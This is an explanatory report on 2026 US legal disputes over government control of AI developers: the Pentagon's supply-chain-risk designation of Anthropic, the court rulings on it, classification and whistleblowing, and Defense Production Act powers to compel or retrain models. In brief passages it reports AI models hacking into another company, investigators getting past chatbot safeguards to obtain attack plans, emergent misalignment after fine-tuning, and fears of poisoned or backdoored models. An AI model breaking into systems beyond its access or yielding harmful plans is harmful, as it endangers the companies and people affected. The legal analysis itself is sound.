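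The NSA has disputed the story, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta, 2026).

Keeping a half-finished attack quiet while others strengthen their defences is ordinary good practice in computer security, but in this case most of the people who had to strengthen them did not hear about the attack until December. Security researchers usually limit this problem by setting a publication date, which a classified finding does not need. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness in encryption that endangers banks can help it read foreign messages. The episode counts against one of Aschenbrenner's premises, however, since rival companies reported the same danger to the government without first merging.

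### Published results, outside researchers and whistleblowers

Developers publish test results when they release a model. Classification can't withdraw those results, but it can keep later ones secret. If the government adapts a commercial model for secret work, the published results still describe the commercial version, which may refuse requests that the adapted one accepts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them black out passages to protect national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, so readers would know that something was missing but not whether it was reassuring.

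The loss would be greater if the most capable models existed only inside a state project. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents of its own. A secret project would have had little reason to admit such incidents, and often no legal way to do so. Published government tests can also make failures public. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. Customers and legislators could press the companies to fix the safeguards without seeing the plans.

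Outside researchers would lose almost all access. To study a classified model they would need a clearance, a sponsor and a need to know, and foreign nationals can seldom get a full clearance. Just by questioning seven models, Jensen and colleagues found that some advised escalation more readily than others. No outsider could do this with a model on a secret network. Cleared government testers can do some of this work, and they may know things about weapons that academics don't. But they work for the government, which is also the customer, and another team can't repeat a secret experiment to find its mistakes.

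Employees who see a danger can report it through narrow legal channels, but anyone who gives classified details to a newspaper risks prison. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious risks to state or federal authorities, but the state can't permit them to reveal classified information. Federal law lets employees of Pentagon contractors report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to inspectors general and members of Congress. That protection does not cover contractors' work for intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate routes to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees.

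Employees also need a clearance to keep their jobs, so whoever can withdraw it can end a career. Congress has banned withdrawing clearances in retaliation, but an employee's main remedy is an appeal within the executive branch. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to judge whether someone deserves a clearance. An engineer who resigns from a commercial laboratory over safety can work for a competitor and, within the limits of her contract, describe much of what worried her. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, she would have no competitor to join and might need the project's permission to leave.

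The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have evidence it can verify about high-stakes AI, rather than having to trust institutions. Officials could provide some of that evidence without exposing weights or attack methods. They could publish which models they tested, for which dangers, whether each passed and what the developer changed, and keep the test questions in a secret annex. Congress already requires this arrangement when the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon. For tests of AI models, the June memorandum requires agencies to submit standard methods for review before publication "where appropriate", and lets officials decide when that is.

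## Whether a government may exclude a supplier over its safety terms

Officials can't classify a company's model because they dislike its terms, but they can stop buying it. Nobody in the Anthropic litigation disputed that. The lawsuits concerned a more severe measure, the supply chain risk designation, which also kept the company out of other firms' defence contracts. Hegseth issued two designations, under separate statutes, on 3 March 2026. A judge in San Francisco struck down one in August, and appeals judges in Washington upheld the other in September.

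### Sections 3252 and 4713

Congress passed section 3252 in the defence act for 2011. Lawfare links it to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive. Senators feared that the global market in information technology gave attackers many more openings. The act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it, to spy on it or impair it. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

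Section 4713 comes from a 2018 act that covers the whole federal government. Its definition refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary", and it uses "manipulate", which can describe hostile tampering or ordinary handling, rather than "subvert". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the power rarely used, so judges had almost no precedent.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
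| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the danger | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Products | Information technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology and telecommunications products more generally |
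| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's procurement and information chiefs; give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond; make similar written findings; notify Congress |
| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency head may act first and give notice afterwards |
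| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Section 3252 gives suppliers no right of reply, presumably because Congress had in mind foreign enemies with no constitutional right to a hearing. Section 4713 does give suppliers that right, but Hegseth used the urgent procedure to exclude Anthropic at once. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received his formal determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after the date on the document.

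Section 3252 does not let the Pentagon bar a company from supplying other agencies. It also does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its defence work, so a shipbuilder's accountants could keep using Claude for invoices.

Congress also restricted lawsuits over section 3252 when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons. Lawfare argues that this restriction may block challenges only to the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had other ways to get into court. The Pentagon then filed its entire record on the public docket, so there was little secrecy left to protect. Lawfare explains that section 4713 provides a simpler path, because a supplier can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice.

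### Michael's memorandum

The Pentagon's whole written case for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon regulations assign this risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael later explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation in 2025, but nobody had amended the regulations.

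Besides the danger that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, Michael described "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He also warned of hidden biases and back doors. He then explained how a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
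2. It claimed an approval role in operational decisions.
3. It used the talks for its own publicity and grew hostile in the press.
4. Its leaders questioned a use of Claude, during active operations, that their contract with the prime contractor clearly allowed.

The memorandum contains two theories. The first is that restrictive terms are themselves a supply chain risk because they give Anthropic an "operational veto", which Michael wrote was enough on its own to meet the legal definition. This theory requires almost no evidence about Anthropic's intentions or abilities, since Anthropic never hid its terms, but it depends on a very broad reading of the statute. The second theory, which does require such evidence, is that the terms and the public quarrel were warning signs that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model.

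Michael did not discuss the Pentagon's own testing of Claude, or any measure milder than exclusion, such as a shorter contract or an independent check on each new model.

### The March injunction and the refused stay

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a court decides the case. It stopped the government from carrying out the president's ban, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

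Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation, and on 8 April three judges refused. In the text printed by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they said a refusal by Anthropic had prompted Hegseth's determination. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. Their ruling addressed interim harm and left the legal question open. The judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to the law firm Jones Walker, and they sped up the schedule. They also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, a point Lin had already treated as decisive.

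MeriTalk reported that, after the two orders, the surviving designation still blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Lin's injunction allowed civilian agencies to go back to Claude and defence firms to use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges leaned towards the government at the hearing on 19 May. Gregory Katsas remarked that Anthropic's model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model, including those of the suppliers the Pentagon was bringing in to replace Anthropic. Anthropic differed from those suppliers in that the Pentagon distrusted it, and the two judges suggested that distrust and unpredictability together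 might be enough to justify the supply-risk label.

### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted summary judgment to Anthropic on most of its claims. Summary judgment is a decision without trial on facts that nobody seriously disputes. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair procedure, violated section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and against several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

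The sabotage theory failed mainly on the facts. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a deployed Claude model is static, so it cannot drift, and that the company cannot access it. Before each new model is used, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The government offered no contrary evidence, and it changed its account. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk of future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the danger was a poisoned new model.

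But any software supplier could sabotage its product, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had announced an audit of Anthropic's existing software for malicious intrusions, and the government never claimed the audit found any.

Lin also relied on what officials did around the time of the designation. Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The morning after the designation, Michael wrote that a deal was "very close". In April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos. The government did not explain why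 it would seek such help from a company it suspected of sabotage.

The Defense Production Act threat is the weakest part of this evidence, because a supplier can be both essential and risky, and the Pentagon feared exactly that it had come to depend on one it didn't trust. Agencies might likewise use Mythos for narrow defensive work while keeping it out of weapons systems. Michael's email is much harder to explain. The talk of sabotage added nothing to the government's case if the contract terms were the real problem. But if Anthropic might poison its models, signing a contract would not have removed that risk, and the government's own lawyers said in a later filing that their worry remained "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights.

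### Retaliation, notice and procedure

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found the motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael's memorandum gave the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon as a reason to distrust the company.

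The government replied that it would have treated Anthropic the same way if the company had refused the terms quietly. Lin pointed out that the same restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and that officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February counts against Lin's finding, however, because he tied the designation to the contract terms and set no condition about publicity. The refusal alone would plausibly have led to some kind of exclusion, but it seems less likely that a quiet refusal would have led to a ban across the whole government and a boycott by every defence contractor.

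Courts usually give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer, and weigh a contractor's speech against the needs of the work. Lin held that this balancing test didn't apply because a boycott by third parties goes far beyond ending a contract. She also held that Anthropic would win under the test anyway. At the hearing she asked whether ending a contract only to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

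On fair procedure, Lin drew on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier, in a case where Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, had challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company. The judges held that, unless there is a particular need for haste, officials must notify a company, show it their unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. Lin saw no reason to give an American supplier less protection. A hearing would clearly have been useful, since Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could have corrected in a letter.

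The breaches of section 3252 were the easiest part of the case. Lin read "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, and a published contract term is not covert. Hegseth had stated that milder measures were unavailable, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin disagreed, because the skipped steps were central to a designation and Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information. She separately took the timing as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext, because Michael had produced the factual basis one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

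The Pentagon's best argument against relying on milder measures was that, even if it stopped buying Claude itself, Claude would still reach its systems inside other companies' products. Lin noted that the memorandum never raised this problem, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with firms that officials have suspended or debarred. Those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, though, so they might not keep out the standard version of Claude. The Pentagon could still have written a requirement into its contracts with the firms concerned.

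Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, granted a permanent injunction, and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Responding for the America First Policy Institute the next day, Thayer agreed with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. This is the veto theory again, which Lin had rejected based on the wording of section 3252, whereas the D.C. Circuit was working with different wording.

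### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The court denied Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one, and Katsas wrote the majority opinion. He held that Hegseth had not exceeded the limits in the 2018 act or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The most detailed account of the statutory reasoning is *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. According to CCIA, the majority owed the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments.

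Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote section 4713 against hostile states and other bad actors, so officials could call a supplier a risk only if it had some ill intent. The majority found no such requirement in the definition's verbs, and held that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It held that "manipulate" can mean to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and that "deny" can mean to decline to grant or allow. Read that way, neither word depends on motive or secrecy.

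Applied to Claude, the reasoning seems to be that Anthropic controls the product by shaping how the model works, and denies the Pentagon part of the product's function by refusing to allow certain uses. The Pentagon thinks those uses may matter in war. On this reasoning, neither Anthropic's honesty about the limits it sets nor its good faith is a defence.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this reading of the statute. Using the same methods of interpretation, along with the history of the act, she concluded that Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On her reading, Anthropic was not a supply chain risk, because its open insistence on its terms was neither subversive nor deceptive. She added that under the majority's definition, a contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the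 Pentagon finds unreasonable is definitely a manipulator, not just possibly one.

The text supports the majority in two ways. In 2018 Congress chose "any person" over the older word "adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But "any person" settles who can pose a risk and leaves open what that person must be doing. Lawyers usually read a general word such as "manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage" as covering acts of the same kind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

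The consequences of the majority's reading also count against it. Almost every software licence limits what the user may do, and every developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests has designed its product to withhold a function. If all of that is "manipulation", the definition covers almost every supplier. The remaining limits are the required findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do, and judges tend to defer on both. Under Henderson's reading, officials who suspect a supplier but can't prove hostility would have to use ordinary procurement powers, which are slower and may not reach subcontractors. That drawback seems tolerable when the supplier is a domestic company with a published policy.

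### How both rulings can stand

Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's decisions go to the Ninth Circuit, while Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over section 4713 cases. Only the Supreme Court can review both courts' decisions. The two statutory rulings are compatible because each court reviewed a separate designation under a statute with its own definition. A published usage limit may not be the act of an "adversary" under section 3252 but may still count as manipulation by "any person" under section 4713.

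The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin reviewed three government actions, including a boycott that the government admitted had no legal basis, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion. But Lin also found that the section 3252 designation itself punished speech, and Hegseth issued both designations on the same day over the same dispute. On due process, the D.C. Circuit could point to the urgent procedure in section 4713, which has no counterpart in section 3252. Anthropic responds that there was nothing urgent about terms the Pentagon had accepted for two years.

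The practical position in the autumn of 2026 was roughly this:

- The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its purchases and from its contractors' work under section 4713.
- The section 3252 designation was void, which made little difference to the Pentagon's own buying while section 4713 remained available.
- Civilian agencies could use Claude again, and could not enforce the president's ban.
- Defence contractors could do unrelated business with Anthropic, whatever Hegseth's post had said.

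Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on 13 October, asking for review by the three judges or by all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

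As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant very few requests for rehearing. Even a rehearing would not by itself lift the exclusion, because the judges refused to suspend it in April. The government could appeal Lin's judgment to the Ninth Circuit, where its challenge to her earlier injunction was already pending.

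### What other suppliers risk

The designation hurt Anthropic's business before any court had ruled on it. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, from Claude to a competing model. Law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Its lawsuit gave it a reason to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the figures.

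Other suppliers had to work out whether Claude had been used to make their products. Trade associations told Lin that members were freezing partnerships and re-engineering what they sold to the government, and that they had no clear guidance on software Claude had helped to write. A contractor can replace a chatbot fairly quickly, but finding every line of code that Claude wrote over two years is a much bigger job. The Pentagon never said whether this was necessary.

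A supplier may still lawfully turn down the Pentagon's terms. Lin treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose another vendor, and nothing in the D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes refusal an offence. But since September, if a supplier sells to the government and keeps a limit on use, officials can treat that limit as a security risk, even if the supplier has not lied, threatened anyone or tampered with a product. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The warning describes the legal exposure accurately, but it is unclear how often officials will use the power, since every exclusion also deprives the Pentagon of a supplier.

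Applying Henderson's phrase "willing and able" leads to an odd result. Anthropic could not enforce its policy on Pentagon systems, while OpenAI could block a use if it controls its monitoring software as it says. Under the majority's definition, OpenAI is the clearer case of a supplier that can "deny" a function, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. The difference was how much the Pentagon trusted each company, which a competitor can't verify and a court can barely review. Developers now have a legal reason to hesitate before building stronger safeguards into military products, because an effective safeguard is stronger evidence that the developer has control.

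European and British rules are not obviously more favourable to suppliers. The EU's defence procurement directive lets authorities exclude a supplier that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to a member state's security, and they may use protected intelligence as evidence. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a company they consider a threat to national security on a public debarment list, subject to appeal. Neither rule mentions an adversary, and "reliability" may be an even looser standard than "manipulate".

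A supplier can reduce its exposure by defining its limits precisely, settling exceptions before an operation and promising continued service during any handover. These steps make it harder for officials to show that only exclusion would work. Anthropic had offered to continue service during a handover, but the Pentagon still excluded the company. A developer that never sells to the government has much less to lose from exclusion, provided that officials cannot compel it to sell.

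## Whether a government may compel a developer to supply or change a model

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other orders. A company that wilfully refuses without a valid ground commits a crime. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never did, so no court has decided whether it can override a developer's safety commitments.

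The day after the threat, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether the government may compel a developer depends on what it demands. An order for more of the same product raises few legal questions, while an order to retrain a model raises many.

### Priority, allocation and penalties

Title I of the act contains the compulsory powers. Under the priority power, officials rate a contract, which makes it a rated order. *Priorities and Allocations*, a part of the FAR, defines the term to include subcontracts and purchase orders. A contractor with a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a demand for Claude could reach Anthropic through Palantir. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year by its own estimate, and most suppliers treat them as ordinary paperwork.

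The Commerce Department's regulations, 15 CFR part 700, require suppliers to accept these orders but list some grounds for refusal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) includes these, and Rozenshtein quotes the second in the same words in 2026:

- the buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the supplier does not supply, or a service it does not perform;
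- the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

A supplier may use these grounds only if it treats its customers alike, and they apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Anthropic could therefore have cited its usage policy to refuse a rated order from Hegseth, at least until the Commerce Department told it to accept. Hegseth can place rated orders himself but can't remove these grounds without Commerce.

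The power to allocate goes further. According to the statutory text that FindLaw reproduces, the president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities for national defence, how much they get and on what conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department can order a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, cap the amount of a material that goes to a given use, or issue a directive that requires or forbids particular actions. A directive can, for instance, make a company stop producing an item or use a facility for another purpose.

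The regulations also let officials use allocation only if the priority power can't secure enough supply, or if using that power would severely disrupt the civilian economy. Officials must write a plan first and spread the burden equitably among suppliers. To control the general civilian distribution of a material, they must also find it scarce and critical, and the president must approve the finding. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes that last test as a condition for using any Title I power. On that reading, officials would have had to find Claude scarce while its competitors were selling similar models to the Pentagon. The regulations apply the test only to general civilian distribution, which seems closer to the statute's reference to controlling distribution in the marketplace.

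The penalty for wilful disobedience is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, although general sentencing law allows larger fines for companies. A large developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives could face prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that still refused would be in contempt of court. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges can sometimes do so within days.

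The act protects companies from damages or penalties for anything that results from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over airliners delivered late because the manufacturer had put military work first during the Vietnam War, and an appeals court held in 1976 that the act could excuse the delay. But the act doesn't make the government reimburse a company that still bears a loss. Chemical companies made the defoliant Agent Orange under government orders that relied on the act, and later paid into a $180 million settlement with sick veterans. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused two of the companies reimbursement. A developer forced to supply a model for autonomous weapons could also bear losses without reimbursement if its model killed people it wasn't meant to target.

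### Seventy-six years of renewals

Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War and gave most of it an expiry date. It has renewed the act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Levin (2025) told a House committee that some renewals changed little or nothing except the end date.

Recent renewals have been short. The act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and the 2026 defence act then extended it until 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee drafted a further extension to 11 December in *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the same clause appears in the stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record for 1 September. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the House passed that bill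 by 370 votes to 48 and the president signed it the next day. Most of the act therefore expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

A few sections never expire, including the protection from liability. Another permanent section bars officials from using Title I to make anyone help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a cabinet-level official he has chosen authorises it. Anthropic could cite that section as a sign that Congress takes objections to some weapons seriously. The government could answer that Congress made an exception for those weapons and none for autonomous ones.

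During the Korean War, officials used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. They have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes. They have used other parts of the act widely. In January 2001 the Clinton administration ordered gas companies to keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility near bankruptcy, after they had refused for fear that it wouldn't pay. The order, which relied partly on the act, overrode the sellers' terms but lasted less than three weeks. In March 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it did not normally make. The company was already preparing to build them, so nobody tested the order in court.

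The government has recently often used the act to subsidize companies rather than compel them. In October 2026 the administration planned to use the act's funds to raise refinery output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

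In October 2023, President Biden used the act to issue Executive Order 14110, which required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order relied on the Title VII power to collect information from businesses. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. As a precedent, it helps the government show that the act covers AI. But it left developers free to decide what to do about their test results, so it offers little guidance on whether officials can order changes to a model.

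Hegseth apparently had the much stronger Title I powers in mind when he threatened Anthropic on 24 February 2026. Rozenshtein thought the legal uncertainty might be the point, because a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without a court ruling on it. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic refused two days later, and Hegseth turned to supply chain law.

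A House bill, H.R. 7688, would let the president use the priority power only in a declared national, natural or public health emergency and would renew the act until 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. This limit is weaker than it looks because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are usually in force at once. The Congressional Research Service's account of the bill mentions no protection for a supplier's safety terms.

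### More capacity on existing terms

If the Pentagon, in a crisis, wanted several times as much of Claude's computing capacity and accepted both of Anthropic's usage limits, a rated order would almost certainly be lawful. The government would be asking for an existing product under its existing licence, and Rozenshtein notes that it already uses the priority power for software and IT services. The major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from unclear statutes, would not help Anthropic much, because Congress plainly authorised putting defence orders first. The order also would not force the company to express anything.

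Anthropic's main objections could be that it lacked the chips to deliver on time, or that officials had gone beyond a priority order and reserved its capacity without first showing a shortage. Such a reservation might affect safety even though the usage policy stayed in force. If the reserved capacity included the computers Anthropic uses to test new models, the company would have to delay either the tests or the models.

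The Pentagon would pay the usual price. Civilian customers who had to wait could not sue Anthropic for obeying the order, and they probably could not recover their losses from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that lost a valuable contract to buy steel when the government took the mill's output during the First World War.

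### The same model without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was most likely to demand the same Claude model for the Pentagon without the limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. To comply, Anthropic would only have to give up its contractual right to object, since it has no technical means of enforcing those limits on Pentagon systems.

The government would say that it was ordering the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. The Commerce Department could remove Anthropic's ground for refusing a buyer who rejects its regular terms. Officials could instead use the allocation power and cite the president's authority to set "conditions". Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without them. Bullock thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein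 agrees that the question is open, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

Commerce's own regulations, which Rozenshtein doesn't discuss on this point, weaken the government's position. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* forbids a supplier to impose terms that differ from those it used before the order arrived. The rule stops a company from inventing obstacles to defence work, and it seems to be written on the assumption that the old terms continue. Anthropic's two limits were about two years old. Officials would also have to explain how a disagreement over licence terms amounted to a shortage, and why an order that applied to Anthropic alone was equitable. They could point out that no comparable model was yet running on the same classified networks, though that argument was stronger in February than after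 the Pentagon had brought in other suppliers.

Commerce wrote these rules and can change them. The act exempts regulations issued under it from most of the usual rulemaking procedure, and officials may skip public comment in urgent cases. Anthropic would have had the better case under the rules as they stood, but the government could have improved its position considerably with a quick amendment, provided the amendment was consistent with the act.

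The major questions doctrine would matter here. Congress clearly gave the president power to direct industry, but it is much less clear that Congress meant an industrial supply law to settle whether software may kill without human approval. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the doctrine doesn't belong in national security cases. But Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court has since used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which the government had defended as a response to foreign threats.

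A developer's free speech claim would probably fail, because a limit on what a buyer does with a product is closer to conduct than to expression. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) would help the government. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut federal funds to universities whose law schools refused military recruiters equal access. It reasoned that admitting recruiters did not make a school endorse the military's views, and added that Congress could have required the access directly.

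Anthropic could still seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a company might argue that its right to restrict its software is property. But it would have trouble proving the market value of a permission it had never sold. Courts also usually let the taking proceed and award money later, which is a poor remedy for a company that refused on safety grounds.

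### A model retrained not to refuse

The Pentagon might instead find that the model itself refuses some military requests, and order Anthropic to train those refusals out. Anthropic's staff would then have to write or select examples, run the training and check the result.

The text of the act gives the government some support. It lets the president require performance by any person "he finds to be capable", and does not mention what that person normally sells. Its definition of services covers the development of a "critical technology item", which could describe retraining Claude. Federal emergency and homeland security agencies have taken the view that they can make companies accept contracts for products those companies do not ordinarily make. Anthropic has also weakened its best argument by training Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial model does, because officials could say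 that removing refusals for government customers is a service it already performs.

Baker rejects the agencies' broad view. He writes that if Congress had meant to make companies supply unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The act's wording supports him. It lets the president compel acceptance of orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests a power to move orders up the queue rather than to commission new goods. Commerce's default rule also lets a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply.

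In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, a law firm commentary, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) go further than Rozenshtein on the technology. They argue that training shapes how a model reasons, so removing its safety training creates a "fundamentally different system" whose behaviour is unpredictable where mistakes matter most. If a judge accepted this, the government would clearly be ordering a new product. "Fundamentally different" is somewhat overstated, because openly published models have kept most of their abilities after researchers removed their refusals. The warning about unpredictability has better support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and some then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The Pentagon could therefore get a model that refuses less often but is less reliable in ways neither side intended.

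Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis because it expressly allows compulsion, but Rozenshtein thinks courts may still be reluctant to make a company build something that fundamentally conflicts with its own product.

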